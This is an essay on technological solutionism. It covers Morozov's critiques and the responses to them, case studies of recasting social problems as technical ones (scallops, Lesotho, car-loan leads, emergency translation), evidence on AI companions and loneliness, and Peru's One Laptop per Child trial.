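A dispute from August 2026 gives a more concrete case. British citizens had begun using AI to write objections and appeals, and a leader in *The Economist* warned that the volume would overwhelm the state. It recommended cutting back procedural rights and replacing the cycle of applications, decisions and appeals with AI. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2026), in *The downside of robot solutionism*, objects that citizens would find other ways to fight back. On Morozov's argument, there is another objection. Appeals are slow and expensive, but they are one of the few ways officials learn that a rule has treated somebody wrongly,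 and a faster system without them would lose that information.

### Neighbouring terms

Writers often use "solutionism" interchangeably with several other words. These words refer to different beliefs, and a person can hold all of them or only one.

| Term | The belief | Someone who holds only this belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solutionism | A messy social situation is a well-defined problem with a technical solution | A designer who offers the smart fork as the answer to obesity but has no opinion about technology in general |
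| Technological determinism | Technology follows its own course and society has to adapt | A writer who thinks the internet is ruining our powers of attention and that nobody can prevent it |
| Techno-optimism | Technology will make life better overall | An economist who expects two centuries of falling child mortality to continue but proposes no device |
| Technocracy | Experts should decide instead of elected politicians | A supporter of letting central bankers set interest rates |
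| Technochauvinism | A computer does a job better than the alternatives | A restaurant owner who replaces perfectly good paper menus with QR codes |

The data journalist Meredith Broussard introduced the term "technochauvinism" in *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018) for the assumption that technology is always the solution. The term concerns the choice of tool. The restaurant owner has only picked the worse tool, because everyone agrees on what a menu is for. A solutionist may pick an excellent tool but misdescribe the problem it is meant to solve.

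Morozov firmly rejects technological determinism. Slee (2013), in *Evgeny Morozov's "To Save Everything, Click Here"*, places him with the critic Raymond Williams, who thought that societies shape their media, and against Marshall McLuhan, who thought that media shape societies. Morozov accuses another critic, Nicholas Carr, of treating the brain as endlessly plastic and the internet as completely fixed. The New Atlantis reviewer, in *The Imperfectionist*, thinks this is unfair to Carr, who is attacking the same uncritical attitude to technology. Schüll noticed a difficulty in Morozov's own position, since his book is full of gadgets that change how people behave. Morozov replied that he had included them partly because nobody would buy a book that was only about ideology.

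Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) combines the beliefs. Current Affairs' *'Techno-Optimism' is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) points out that Andreessen lists "trust and safety" and "risk management" among his enemies. An optimist about technology doesn't have to agree with him. Someone could expect a great deal from new medicines because regulators check them.

### A car that will not start

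Morozov's second complaint is hardest to accept when the imperfection he wants to protect kills people. In a 2013 *Wall Street Journal* article, he distinguished "good smart" devices, which inform people and leave them in charge, from "bad smart" ones, which make some choices hard or impossible. A reply in HuffPost illustrates the bad kind with a breathalyser that stops a drunk driver from starting the car. Morozov allowed in the article that such limits might be acceptable where lives are at stake, as in driving, but he did not want the same logic applied everywhere. His position therefore needs a reason for making that exception and not others.

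The legal scholar Michael Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, calls devices of this kind "impossibility structures" because they prevent an offence instead of punishing it. He cites the older example of the steering-column lock, which West Germany made compulsory on new cars to stop thieves. American courts already order many convicted drunk drivers to fit breath-testing locks. Repeat arrests fall by about two-thirds while the lock is in the car, but most of the benefit disappears once it comes out. So the lock prevents the offence without reforming the offender, which is what Weinberg wanted from a technological fix. In 2021 Congress told the road safety regulator to require all new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers, but the regulator missed its November 2024 deadline.

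In a passage quoted in a New Atlantis blog post, Morozov argues against making wrongdoing impossible, because the opportunity "to err, to sin, to do the wrong thing" is part of human freedom. This is a weak argument against locks that stop drunk people from driving, because the people killed by drunk drivers are often passengers, pedestrians and other drivers. The law already forbids endangering them. A driver with a lock can still get drunk and call a taxi, and the moral choice about whether to drive just moves to earlier in the evening.

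But the lock also prevents justified exceptions and civil disobedience. A woman who has had three glasses of wine may need to drive away from a violent husband or a wildfire. A court could excuse her afterwards, but the car would not start. Engineers could add an override that records each use, but some drunk drivers would misuse it. Disobedience matters because bad laws are harder to get rid of if people cannot break them. Rosa Parks could refuse to give up her seat in Montgomery in 1955 because nothing on the bus physically enforced segregation, and her arrest helped to end it. This objection matters less for the lock, since hardly anybody drives drunk to protest against drink-driving laws.

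Sober drivers have a more practical objection, that the sensor might wrongly stop them from starting their cars. If America's roughly 230 million licensed drivers each started a car twice a day, a sensor that wrongly stopped one sober start in 10,000 would strand about 46,000 people daily. A better sensor would fix this serious defect, which has nothing to do with the value of imperfection.

The second complaint therefore mostly fails for drunk driving, apart from the emergencies. It is stronger when the person most at risk is the one the device controls, as with a fridge that locks at night, or when people disagree about the rule. For example, a filter that blocks seditious posts before publication might be more accurate than any censor, which would make it worse.

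Morozov himself uses a device to make bad behaviour impossible. While he writes, he locks his phone and internet cable in a safe with a timer, along with the screwdrivers he could use to open it. Schüll asked how this differed from the self-control apps he criticises. He answered that putting the phone in the safe is an act of will, then conceded that the safe is "like a gated community at the level of my self", because it changes nothing about the companies that distract him. His answer points to a real difference, that he chose the lock himself. But people buy smart forks voluntarily too, so the same reasoning would excuse many of the gadgets in his book.

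### What the reviewers objected to

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, treated the second complaint as the whole book. ITIF's *Evgeny Morozov is Not Impressed* defines solutionism as the belief that the world needs fixing, and finds no convincing argument in the book for leaving social problems unsolved. This misreads Morozov, who says that climate change and obesity are important and urgent and wants different responses to them. It is fair to demand such an argument where he does recommend leaving things alone, however, and he asserts that political ambiguity is beneficial without showing how large the benefit is.

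ITIF's objection to Morozov's alternatives is stronger. Morozov praises "erratic" appliances, such as a radio whose sound gets worse as the household uses more electricity, and a caterpillar-shaped extension cord that twitches, as if in pain, when someone leaves devices on standby. He says they make people think by creating problems instead of solving them. ITIF replies that a radio meant to make people notice their energy use is also solutionism. In conversation with Schüll, Morozov partly accepted this point but insisted that such devices don't push the user towards a particular answer. The radio, though, seems to suggest only one answer, which is to use less electricity.

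The New Atlantis reviewer had a similar doubt about Morozov's proposal for parking meters. Santa Monica had installed meters that reset when a car leaves, so that the next driver cannot use the remaining time. Morozov would have let the departing driver choose between leaving the time for a stranger and giving the money to the city, hoping this would get people thinking about public services more generally. The reviewer asks why a moment's thought about parking would carry over into the rest of life, and whether designers should prompt it. Morozov offers no evidence that it would carry over. His scheme is also open to his own first complaint, since it treats a lack of civic reflection as something a meter could improve.

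Alison Powell, who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, thought its argument about solutionism "much stronger" than its argument about "Internet-centrism", the belief that the internet is a revolutionary force and a model for everything else. She is sometimes counted among those who found the book thin, but she meant only the second argument, which she thought got little further than pointing out that it isn't all about the internet. She admired the chapters on subjects like predictive policing, where police forces use crime data to decide where to patrol. Her complaint was that Morozov lacked an account of power, which he later tried to supply.

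Schüll's own objection concerns Morozov's evidence. He attacks the Quantified Self movement, whose members track their sleep, weight and moods, for reducing a life to numbers. She had been spending time with them and found them reflective, playful and suspicious of their own measurements. Morozov admitted that he had relied on the movement's manifestos and said he had no intention of meeting its members: "I can't stand them!" This weakens the book more than he seemed to think, because he did what he accuses solutionists of doing, which is describing people's lives without looking closely at them.

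Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and founded the Roots of Progress, accepted the label. In a 2021 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, he rejected the idea that technology can solve everything and proposed using "solutionism" for the belief that problems are real but solvable, by whatever means. He thought this view was as far from complacent optimism as from despair. Crawford's version keeps much of the first complaint, because someone who wants to solve a problem by any means has reason to describe it correctly. The second complaint remains in dispute, since Crawford assumes the problems are real and Morozov asks who decided that they are.

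### The rhetoric of reaction

Morozov raises the most awkward objection himself. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman studied conservative arguments against the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. Each time he found the same three claims: that a reform will worsen the problem it addresses (perversity), that it will change nothing (futility), or that it will endanger some earlier achievement (jeopardy). Morozov admits that many of his jibes fit these categories. His criticism of the smart fork is a futility argument, for instance, and his criticism of cheap online courses as a threat to the university is a jeopardy argument.

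Morozov defends himself by saying that he does not recommend inaction. That separates him from Hirschman's conservatives, but it doesn't make his three arguments any more reliable. They are easy to make before there is any evidence. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that compulsory car safety features had saved no lives, because protected drivers took more risks. Later studies found that drivers took little extra risk. But a critic who called cigarette filters futile in the 1960s would have been largely right. The arguments can also contradict one another, since a device that changes nothing cannot also make things worse.

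Hirschman found equally stale arguments among progressives, who warned that disaster would follow unless society acted at once, or claimed that history was on their side and resistance was pointless. Promoters of AI now regularly use both arguments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2022 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a proposed AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, was "probably necessary for humanity to survive". These arguments are no more reliable than Morozov's if they haven't been tested.

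### From solutionism to the market

Altman's remark comes from *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (Morozov, 2023), where Morozov gives his target a new name, "A.G.I.-ism". This is the belief that AGI is inevitable and, once safe, good for everyone. He thinks it is a branch of neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets should organise as much of society as possible, and attributes three biases to it.

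Morozov criticizes three preferences. The first is for private providers over public ones. Uber offered cities cheap rides while investors covered its losses, then raised its prices, which stranded people who had come to depend on it instead of buses. Morozov expects AI companies to do the same to hospitals and councils. The second is for adapting to bad conditions over changing them. In 2017 a scheme in Chicago rewarded passengers for avoiding rush hour on a crowded subway line, which was easier than paying for a better line. The third is for efficiency over other aims. An AI trained on hospitals' financial accounts might never reflect what doctors think a hospital is for.

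He added that "digital neoliberalism" would have been as good a name as solutionism, but the definition had changed considerably. The 2013 version concerns how people describe problems and could apply to a government ministry as easily as to a company, while the 2023 version concerns who owns the solution. The later version provides the account of power that Powell requested, but it also requires much more proof, because a few bad companies do not establish that markets fail. A writer at Econlib, a free-market site, makes this objection and denies that Uber, Theranos and Airbnb reveal any systemic flaw. Theranos is a particularly poor example, since its blood test was a fraud and American courts convicted its founder. The prediction about Uber-style price rises is better, because people can check it. So far the price of a given level of AI ability has dropped steeply, though AI companies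 still depend heavily on investors' money.

In 2024 Morozov wrote that "techno-solutionism" and his other old terms did not fully capture Big Tech's hold on the public imagination. He proposed "Panglossian neoliberalism", after Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who believes he lives in the best of all possible worlds. The term describes satisfaction with the world as it is, combined with the conviction that only markets can supply its technology. Morozov thinks Andreessen's manifesto expresses its essence. Conffab's *Can AI Break Out of Panglossian Neoliberalism?* (2024) reproduces the passage, which first appeared in *Boston Review*.

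"Panglossian" is an odd label for people who promise to change everything, because solutionists see problems everywhere and Pangloss sees none. The label makes sense only if their complacency is about institutions. Andreessen is impatient with disease and poverty but content with how venture capital and large companies decide what to build. On that reading, the new label adds to "solutionism" by describing how solutionists leave institutions off their list of things that need fixing.

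### Was AI built for solving problems?

Later in 2024, in the Boston Review essay *The AI We Deserve*, Morozov traced solutionism in AI back to the field's beginnings. He argues that since the 1950s AI researchers have defined intelligence as the pursuit of a goal. His first example is the General Problem Solver, a program that Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote in 1957. It compared the current state with the goal, chose a step that would reduce the difference, and repeated this. It needed precise goals and fixed rules, which solutionists think every problem has.

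Morozov blames the customers for this. Companies, government agencies and the military, which he calls the "Efficiency Lobby", wanted faster clerical work and tighter control. Simon had studied public administration before he turned to artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, later said the field would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade other scientists to fund it. His account is good evidence that scientists outside the field had little say, but weaker evidence that they would have chosen differently, since physicists and biologists might also have liked problem-solving machines.

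As an alternative, Morozov revives an idea from Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist who died in 1941. Storm imagined a Stone Age man strolling with nothing particular in mind, who notices a stone that would make a spearhead and only then has a purpose for it. Morozov had built a language-learning app in a similar way. He noticed a feature in one online service, wondered whether he could link it to two others, and had ChatGPT write the code in an afternoon.

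The app complicates his history of AI. He concedes that today's language models, unlike the General Problem Solver, have no built-in purpose, and that this makes them good for experiment. We can therefore infer little from their origins about what people can do with them. Companies have since trained their models heavily on completing set tasks, which gives them goals again. His remaining complaint is that a company that charges for each query has no reason to help users share answers. He was paying $99 a month for one of his three services. He wants public and cooperative alternatives, and cites Chile's attempt in the early 1970s to give workers computer tools for managing industry. A respondent in the same Boston Review forum observed that his conclusion, that democratic AI requires actual democracy, may seem fairly obvious, but that techno-optimists have missed it.

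By September 2026, Morozov sounded almost enthusiastic about AI. In *Så kan AI bli en kraft för frigörelse*, a Swedish essay in Flamman on AI as a force for emancipation, he calls AI the left's greatest opportunity in a century. His view of the technology has put him at odds with the economist Aaron Benanav. The essay opens with Loren Cole, a cook from Lancashire who used ChatGPT to contest a £60 parking charge. Cole won in court, billed the company for his time and received £462.

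Morozov complains that Cole's victory almost certainly became training data for the model, while Cole's neighbours inherit nothing. He gives no evidence that it became training data. If it did, the neighbours would inherit something, because one who asked the same model about a parking charge would benefit a little from Cole's case, though only on the company's terms.

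## How a social problem is redefined as a technical one

Morozov described solutionism as recasting messy situations as neat problems, but he rarely traced how particular people did this. Sociologists, anthropologists and computer scientists have done so, and their accounts suggest four steps. Someone names the problem, then picks something measurable to stand in for it, because engineers cannot build towards a vague goal. They build a device that improves the stand-in, then report the improvement as progress on the original problem.

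Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give an example from hiring. An employer wants good sales staff, but software cannot search for "good", so the employer has it predict each applicant's sales figures, which are easy to monitor. The predictions may be accurate, and the employer may say that hiring has improved, but whether it has depends on what else makes a good employee, such as being easy to work with.

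### Saving the scallops

The sociologist Michel Callon studied the first step, in which someone names the problem. His *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986) follows three marine biologists who tried to save the scallops of Saint-Brieuc Bay in Brittany. The stock was shrinking in the 1970s, and starfish, cold winters and overfishing had nearly wiped out the scallops at Brest. The biologists had seen Japanese farmers raise larvae on netted collectors, safe from predators, and then sow the young shellfish on the sea bed. They did not know whether larvae of the French species would attach to a collector.

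The biologists' reports also described everyone else involved. They portrayed the fishermen as greedy but aware of their long-term interests, other scientists as knowing almost nothing about scallops but wanting to learn, and the scallops as needing shelter to survive. On this description, all of them could get what they wanted only if the biologists' research went ahead, which made it what Callon calls an "obligatory passage point". He calls the whole manoeuvre "problematization". The town might have discussed stricter limits on fishing, but the problem was now framed as a question about larvae, which the three biologists could answer.

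About a hundred larvae attached in the first experiment, and other scientists accepted this as proof. In later years the collectors stayed empty. The fishermen's delegates had agreed to the plan, but one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen raided the reserve where the young scallops were growing. Callon refuses to call the biologists mistaken, because his method treats every party's account alike. But their framing contained two factual claims that proved wrong. One was that larvae would reliably attach, and the other, which they had checked only with the delegates, was that fishermen would wait.

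The biologists weren't selling anything, and the shortage was real. People can redefine a problem to suit their own expertise without any cynicism.

### How politics drops out

In *The anti-politics machine*, the anthropologist James Ferguson examined a rural development project that Canada and the World Bank funded from 1975 in Lesotho, a small country surrounded by South Africa. The planners described a nation of isolated farmers who needed roads, markets and better livestock. But Lesotho had been sending men to South Africa's mines for generations, and their wages supplied about 70% of rural household income, compared with 6% from crops grown at home. Much of the country's poverty came from how apartheid South Africa treated its migrant workers, which agricultural advisers could not change. The planners left this out and described only the problems they knew how to work on.

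The project's planners expected farmers with better access to buyers to sell more cattle, but the farmers mostly did not. A man away in the mines kept his savings in cattle, partly because his family could not easily spend them while he was gone. Many wives resented this. The project did leave behind a road and government offices, including a police station and a prison, in a district where the state had been weak. Ferguson called development an "anti-politics machine" because it turned poverty and powerlessness into technical matters for experts while extending the power of officials.

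In a 2013 interview with Humanity, Ferguson said he had lost interest in why development projects fail and had begun to ask what they were actually doing. This new question made the book original but limits what it can prove, because a project could both extend the state and raise incomes, and some residents may have wanted the post office. The income figures are better evidence that the framing was wrong, since they show that the planners overlooked where most of people's money came from.

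In *The Will to Improve* (2007), the anthropologist Tania Murray Li describes how colonial officials, missionaries and the staff of recent donor-funded schemes in Indonesia redefined social problems as technical ones, a practice she calls "rendering technical". Experts identify a deficiency and describe it in terms of something they can supply. In the highlands of Central Sulawesi, many villagers had lost land to incoming cocoa growers and were shut out of a national park, but the schemes offered them help with farming and livelihoods. Li objects that such programmes concentrate on what poor people lack and seldom address how other people came to own their land.

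She is less fatalistic than Ferguson because she thinks people can make the issue political again. In 2001 landless farmers occupied part of the park, and the dispute became about who had a right to the land. Hardly any of this involved a new device. Experts can render a problem technical with training courses and seedlings as easily as with software, so solutionism is one version of a wider habit.

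### Problems with no final definition

Rittel and Webber (1973), who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that nobody can write a complete definition of poverty. If they were right, the planners in Lesotho could not have written one either. The paper calls most problems of social policy "wicked", as opposed to the "tame" problems that science deals with. A tame problem, such as a chess puzzle, may be extremely hard, but everyone can agree on what it is and on whether someone has solved it.

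A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because each explanation of it implies a remedy. If people are poor because the economy offers too few jobs, the remedy is economic policy. If they are poor because they lack skills, the remedy is schooling, and if their children are too ill to learn, the remedy is health care. Planners have no natural place to stop looking for causes, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

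If a social problem has no single true definition, it is unfair to blame a planner or a programmer for failing to find one, but fair to blame them for stopping at whichever definition suited them. Rittel and Webber drew too sharp a line between "wicked" and "tame" problems, though, and Turnbull and Hoppe (2019) objected in *Problematizing "wickedness"* that problems differ only by degree. Polio frightened parents and emptied swimming pools, yet it became fairly tame once researchers had a reliable way to test vaccines. Calling a problem wicked can also serve as an excuse, since an official who believes that no definition is final can always commission another study.

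### A chain of stand-ins

The second step is to choose a stand-in, and Passi and Barocas studied a company that did this. One of them spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at an American e-commerce group and observed a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of leads so that dealers would keep buying.

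The staff disagreed about what quality meant, and settled on defining it as whether a dealer could finance the person. Because dealers have different rules, the software would match each person with the dealer most likely to lend. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The team had rough credit scores for about 10% of the leads, and market research suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. So the team used a score above 500 as its measure of quality, and the task became predicting which people had one.

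The prediction failed. Many of the scores came in bands, such as 476 to 525, that straddled the threshold, and the best models did little better than chance on them. Managers eventually halted the project. A business analyst blamed the failure on the thousands of reasons people have for bad credit, which no dataset could capture. That may well explain the failure, but predicting scores was not the company's original goal.

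The choice also affected borrowers. Matching would have given nearly everyone a chance with some dealer, whereas the threshold could have kept anyone scoring below 500 from reaching one. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have repeated any prejudices the dealers already had. Both versions defined quality from the dealers' side and left out whether the loan was good for the borrower.

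Using a stand-in can also make errors hard to detect. Police forces often use arrests to measure crime, although officers arrest people of some races more readily than others for the same conduct. Software trained on arrest records reproduces this bias. If its developers test it on more arrest records, it passes because those records contain the same bias.

Sometimes the technical problem accurately reflects an institution's goal, but the goal itself is at fault. Passi and Barocas discuss universities that use software to work out how little financial aid will attract each applicant. Suppose tuition is $20,000 a year. A university can give one poor student a full scholarship, or split the money into $5,000 discounts for four wealthier students, who each pay the remaining $15,000. Over four years those students bring in $240,000. The software may calculate the aid perfectly, so a critic has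 to object to the university's goal.

### The solutionism trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a group of computer scientists and social scientists list five traps for researchers who try to make machine learning fair (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). The "solutionism trap", a term they based on Morozov's, is the failure to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. Even a careful researcher can fall into it. Someone who starts with a model and keeps widening it to include judges, police officers and local politics may end up with a much better model without ever asking whether to build one.

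They recommend asking that question first. Their example is software that American judges use when deciding whom to release before trial. It predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. They say a designer should compare the software with policies that would make it unnecessary, such as releasing people accused of non-violent offences by default. They also suspect that missing a court date may often be a sign of poverty.

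A later New York study, *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020), supports their definition of the problem more than their view of technology. It found that a clearer summons form cut missed court dates by 13% and text-message reminders cut them by 21%. Prediction software treats missing court as a characteristic of the defendant, whereas reminders are based on the idea that busy people forget their court dates. Text messages are technology too, but they were based on a better account of why people miss court.

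Selbst and colleagues also borrow the phrase "closure by redefinition of the problem" from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. It describes people declaring a problem solved after changing it to fit the solution they have. Selbst and colleagues worry that programmers will treat a system as fair because it satisfies a mathematical formula for fairness. Pinch and Bijker's best-known example, however, turned out well. Inventors offered the air-filled bicycle tyre as a cure for vibration, which did not bother racing cyclists. The tyre then won races, so people accepted it as the solution to a different problem, speed.

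*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) argues that the promoters of predictive policing treated crime as though it followed physical laws, as earthquakes do. In some places fewer than 1% of the predictions were accurate, and some systems pointed disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods. Rehak's explanation is too broad, because some social patterns are fairly regular, such as the rise in violence on hot days. Using arrests as a measure of crime explains the racial pattern better.

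*LLMs in the Real World* follows a translation tool through all four steps. In 2025 an American city announced that residents could text its emergency line in their own language, and the service advertised 55 languages. The problem was that people who speak little English may not get help in time, and the number of languages became the stand-in for that problem. That September, Court and Downing, two of the three researchers, visited the emergency centre with colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali. The system handled only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, although most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters.

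The software company's representative said the tool was meant to shorten response times, but nobody was measuring whether it did. A local news report presented it as a replacement for interpreters, although the city meant it as an extra option. The centre already provided human interpreters for voice calls, including about 4,000 calls in 2024. The tool could still help someone who is hiding from an attacker and cannot speak aloud. Even a poor translation could save that person's life, since the alternative may be no translation at all.

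### Loneliness as a shortage of conversation

AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner, show how far a series of substitutions can move from the original social problem. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that the average American had fewer than three friends and wanted around 15. He thought AI could supply some of the missing connection, though he said it probably wouldn't replace in-person friends. Noam Shazeer, a founder of the companion service Character.AI, had said on a podcast in 2023 that the technology would be "super, super helpful" to people who are lonely or depressed.

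Zuckerberg's figure of fewer than three friends on average is probably too low. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 38% of American adults said they had at least five close friends and 8% said they had none. His redefinition of loneliness matters more than the number. Psychologists usually define loneliness as a painful gap between the relationships people have and the ones they want. Zuckerberg kept the idea of a gap but measured it by counting friends. A company can't manufacture friends, so it offers conversation, one of the things friends provide.

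Companies then build products for conversation. Character.AI let users talk with its characters at any hour. In 2023 the company said that its active users spent about two hours a day on the service. This is a poor measure of success, because a user who made friends and stopped feeling lonely would probably chat less, which would lower the figure. Two hours a day could mean that the product comforts lonely people or that it keeps them at home.

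In randomized trials reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024), people felt less lonely after a short session with a companion chatbot. The improvement was about as large as after chatting with another person and larger than after watching YouTube videos, and it recurred when people used the chatbot daily for a week. This is evidence in the companies' favour because the trials measured loneliness itself, not the number of messages, but it mostly shows how people feel just after a conversation.

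The longer trials are less encouraging. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for ten minutes a day. After 21 days they found no significant overall difference in people's social health or relationships, though a trial of that size could easily miss a small effect in either direction. Fang and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and spent less time socialising. The researchers randomly assigned the style of chatbot and the type of conversation, but not the amount of use, and no group went without a chatbot. The trial therefore cannot show that heavy use made anyone lonely.

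The same caution applies to a Gallup study that 404 Media (November 2026) described in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both. Gallup's finding that about 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship is more relevant to the framing, because it suggests that having nobody to talk to is not the cause for most of those who feel lonely.

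Older research on treating loneliness also casts doubt on the idea. *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi and colleagues, 2011) compared programmes that increased social contact, taught social skills, offered support or helped lonely people change how they thought about others. The last type was the most effective in randomized trials. These programmes helped people, for example, to question the expectation that others will reject them. A chatbot could perhaps teach this, but its designers would have to start from a different description of loneliness.

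Character.AI no longer offers much support to either side. Futurism (October 2026) reported its bankruptcy in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. We can't tell from a bankruptcy whether the product relieved loneliness, since useful companies also fail. But it does show that what people tell a chatbot can be sold, unlike what they tell a human friend, and Zuckerberg's arithmetic leaves this out. TechSpot (November 2026) reported the states' objection to such a sale in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said that user data would move with it, except for the data of people under 18.

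### Every policy simplifies

Defenders of technology companies can fairly reply that everyone who acts on a problem has to narrow it. Many economists, for example, treat poverty as a shortage of money, which ignores caste, corruption and land rights. Yet when Haushofer and Shapiro (2016) studied a charity that gave cash to poor households in Kenya, they found that the families ate better and were happier. The families could also spend the money on problems that no economist had thought of.

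Lawyers narrow problems even more. After a 14-year-old user of Character.AI killed himself in 2024, his mother sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her to proceed with the claim that the app was a defective product. That claim leaves out much about the boy's death, but it let her demand evidence and compensation from the company. Selbst and colleagues themselves call abstraction essential to computing, and Passi and Barocas say that every translation of a goal into a technical problem is "imperfect and partial".

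The objection therefore answers critics who complain only that a framing is narrow, but it doesn't show that all narrow framings are equally good. Until Character.AI agreed to settle the Florida case in January 2026, the mother's lawyers faced opponents with every reason to attack their description, and a judge who could reject it. A company that picks its own stand-in and publishes its own figures has no such opponent unless a regulator or researcher challenges it. Drug companies also have narrow aims and large profits, but regulators make them run trials, and increasingly ask whether a better laboratory result means that patients live longer.

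Several kinds of evidence would show that a framing distorts a problem. The clearest is that the substitute problem improves while the original doesn't, which is visible only if someone measures the two separately. For the emergency line, this would mean recording how quickly help reaches people who text in Nepali. Another is that a remedy based on a different description of the problem does better for the same money. The description may also omit a fact that should have changed the plan, such as the miners' wages in Lesotho. It is also a bad sign when officials keep the device but change its purpose, as the Dutch government did with its contact-tracing app.

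By these tests, the case against describing loneliness as a shortage of conversation is fairly strong but incomplete. The description fits a lonely evening better than years of loneliness. In a more decisive trial, researchers would randomly assign several hundred people who have been lonely for a long time to a companion chatbot, the kind of programme Masi and colleagues found most effective, or a waiting list. Six months later, they would measure the participants' loneliness and how much time they spent with friends. If the chatbot users did as well as those in the programme, Zuckerberg's description would deserve more credit than its critics give it.

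## Schools as a test: laptops, dropout predictions and AI tutors

Researchers have tested technology in schools much more thoroughly than they have tested companion chatbots. A government that runs thousands of similar schools can give a device to some of them at random and compare the pupils' exam results years later. Schools are also a hard case for a technological fix. Sarewitz and Nelson's rules favour devices that provide most of the solution to a problem, and no device provides most of what makes a child learn.

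### What amplification predicts

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, spent about a decade designing technology for education, health and poverty relief. In *Geek Heresy*, he describes computers in Bangalore that sat locked in dusty cabinets because teachers did not know what to do with them, and phone apps for spreading hygiene habits in Africa that failed to improve anyone's health. He concluded that technology amplifies the intentions and abilities that people and institutions already have, but cannot supply the ones they lack. He adapted the idea from the information scholar Philip Agre.

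In a profile on the website Awakin, Toyama says technology can help where "human intent and capacity are already present", or where somebody also pays to build them up. If fancy tools keep failing to produce a better house, he suggests spending more on the carpenter.

Suppose some software makes any school 20% more effective. Pupils in a strong school who normally gain 10 points a year would gain 12, and pupils in a weak school who normally gain 2 would gain 2.4. Both groups benefit, but the gap between their yearly gains grows from 8 points to 9.6. Amplification therefore predicts solid gains where schools and pupils are already strong, and very small gains elsewhere.

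But software could also plausibly help most where teaching is worst, because a mediocre program may be far better than a teacher who is absent or doesn't know the subject. In *One Click Away* (2026), the economists Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2019 study by Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues as an example of larger gains where software replaced especially weak instruction.

Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007), in *Science policies for reducing societal inequities*, proposed a "law" that new technical capacities in an unequal society "will tend disproportionately to benefit the affluent and powerful", and invited readers to look for exceptions. Their main example was medicine, where less than 10% of the world's health research went to problems that caused over 90% of the world's disease. They thought research on poor people's problems, and research that creates public goods, had a reasonable chance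 of reducing inequality. They were less convinced by the common argument that technology helps the poor by making things cheaper.

Toyama would therefore disagree with Woodhouse and Sarewitz about a cheap device that engineers designed for poor children. Woodhouse and Sarewitz might count it as an exception to their law. Toyama would expect little from it unless the schools had teachers who could use it.

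### One Laptop per Child in Peru

In 2005 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a sturdy green and white laptop, the XO, for the One Laptop per Child programme. Its promoters called it the "$100 laptop", but governments ended up paying about $200. Peru bought 902,000, more than any other country, at a cost of about $180 million for the machines alone. Each laptop came with 39 applications and about 200 e-books. It had no internet connection and could not run Windows software, so children could not install video games.

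Peru started with its poorest districts and let researchers assign rural primary schools at random. An early trial found no effect on achievement or enrolment after 15 months. Teachers may have needed more time, so *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) followed a separate set of 531 schools until 2019. The government had assigned 296 of these to receive laptops, starting in 2009, and 235 to go without. By the end of 2009, the chosen schools had one XO per pupil. The other schools later got some too, but never more than about 0.4 per pupil.

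Education researchers usually measure gains in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.25 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. In eight years of national exams for second-graders, pupils with laptops did no better than the others. The researchers ruled out, with 95% confidence, an average gain of more than 0.05 SD in mathematics or 0.03 SD in reading. Tests in the fourth, fifth, sixth and eighth grades showed no improvement either.

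Laptops may even have slowed some children's progress through school. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year was 1 percentage point lower in the laptop schools than the roughly 87% expected without laptops. The share who finished primary school on time was 2.2 points lower, but this could be chance, because a study that checks many outcomes will usually find a few apparent effects. In the published version, Cueto and colleagues (2025) report no significant effects on completing primary or secondary school, or on going to university.

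A survey of 140 of the schools in 2013 suggests why so little changed. The plan included 40 hours of teacher training, and 63% of teachers in the laptop schools reported receiving some, compared with 28% in the other schools. Teachers in the laptop schools were no more skilled with computers than the others, and they used them in class for less than an hour a week more. The children became better at operating the XO laptop, by about 0.4 standard deviations. They also used it more for entertainment, and they did no better overall on tests of reasoning, vocabulary and memory.

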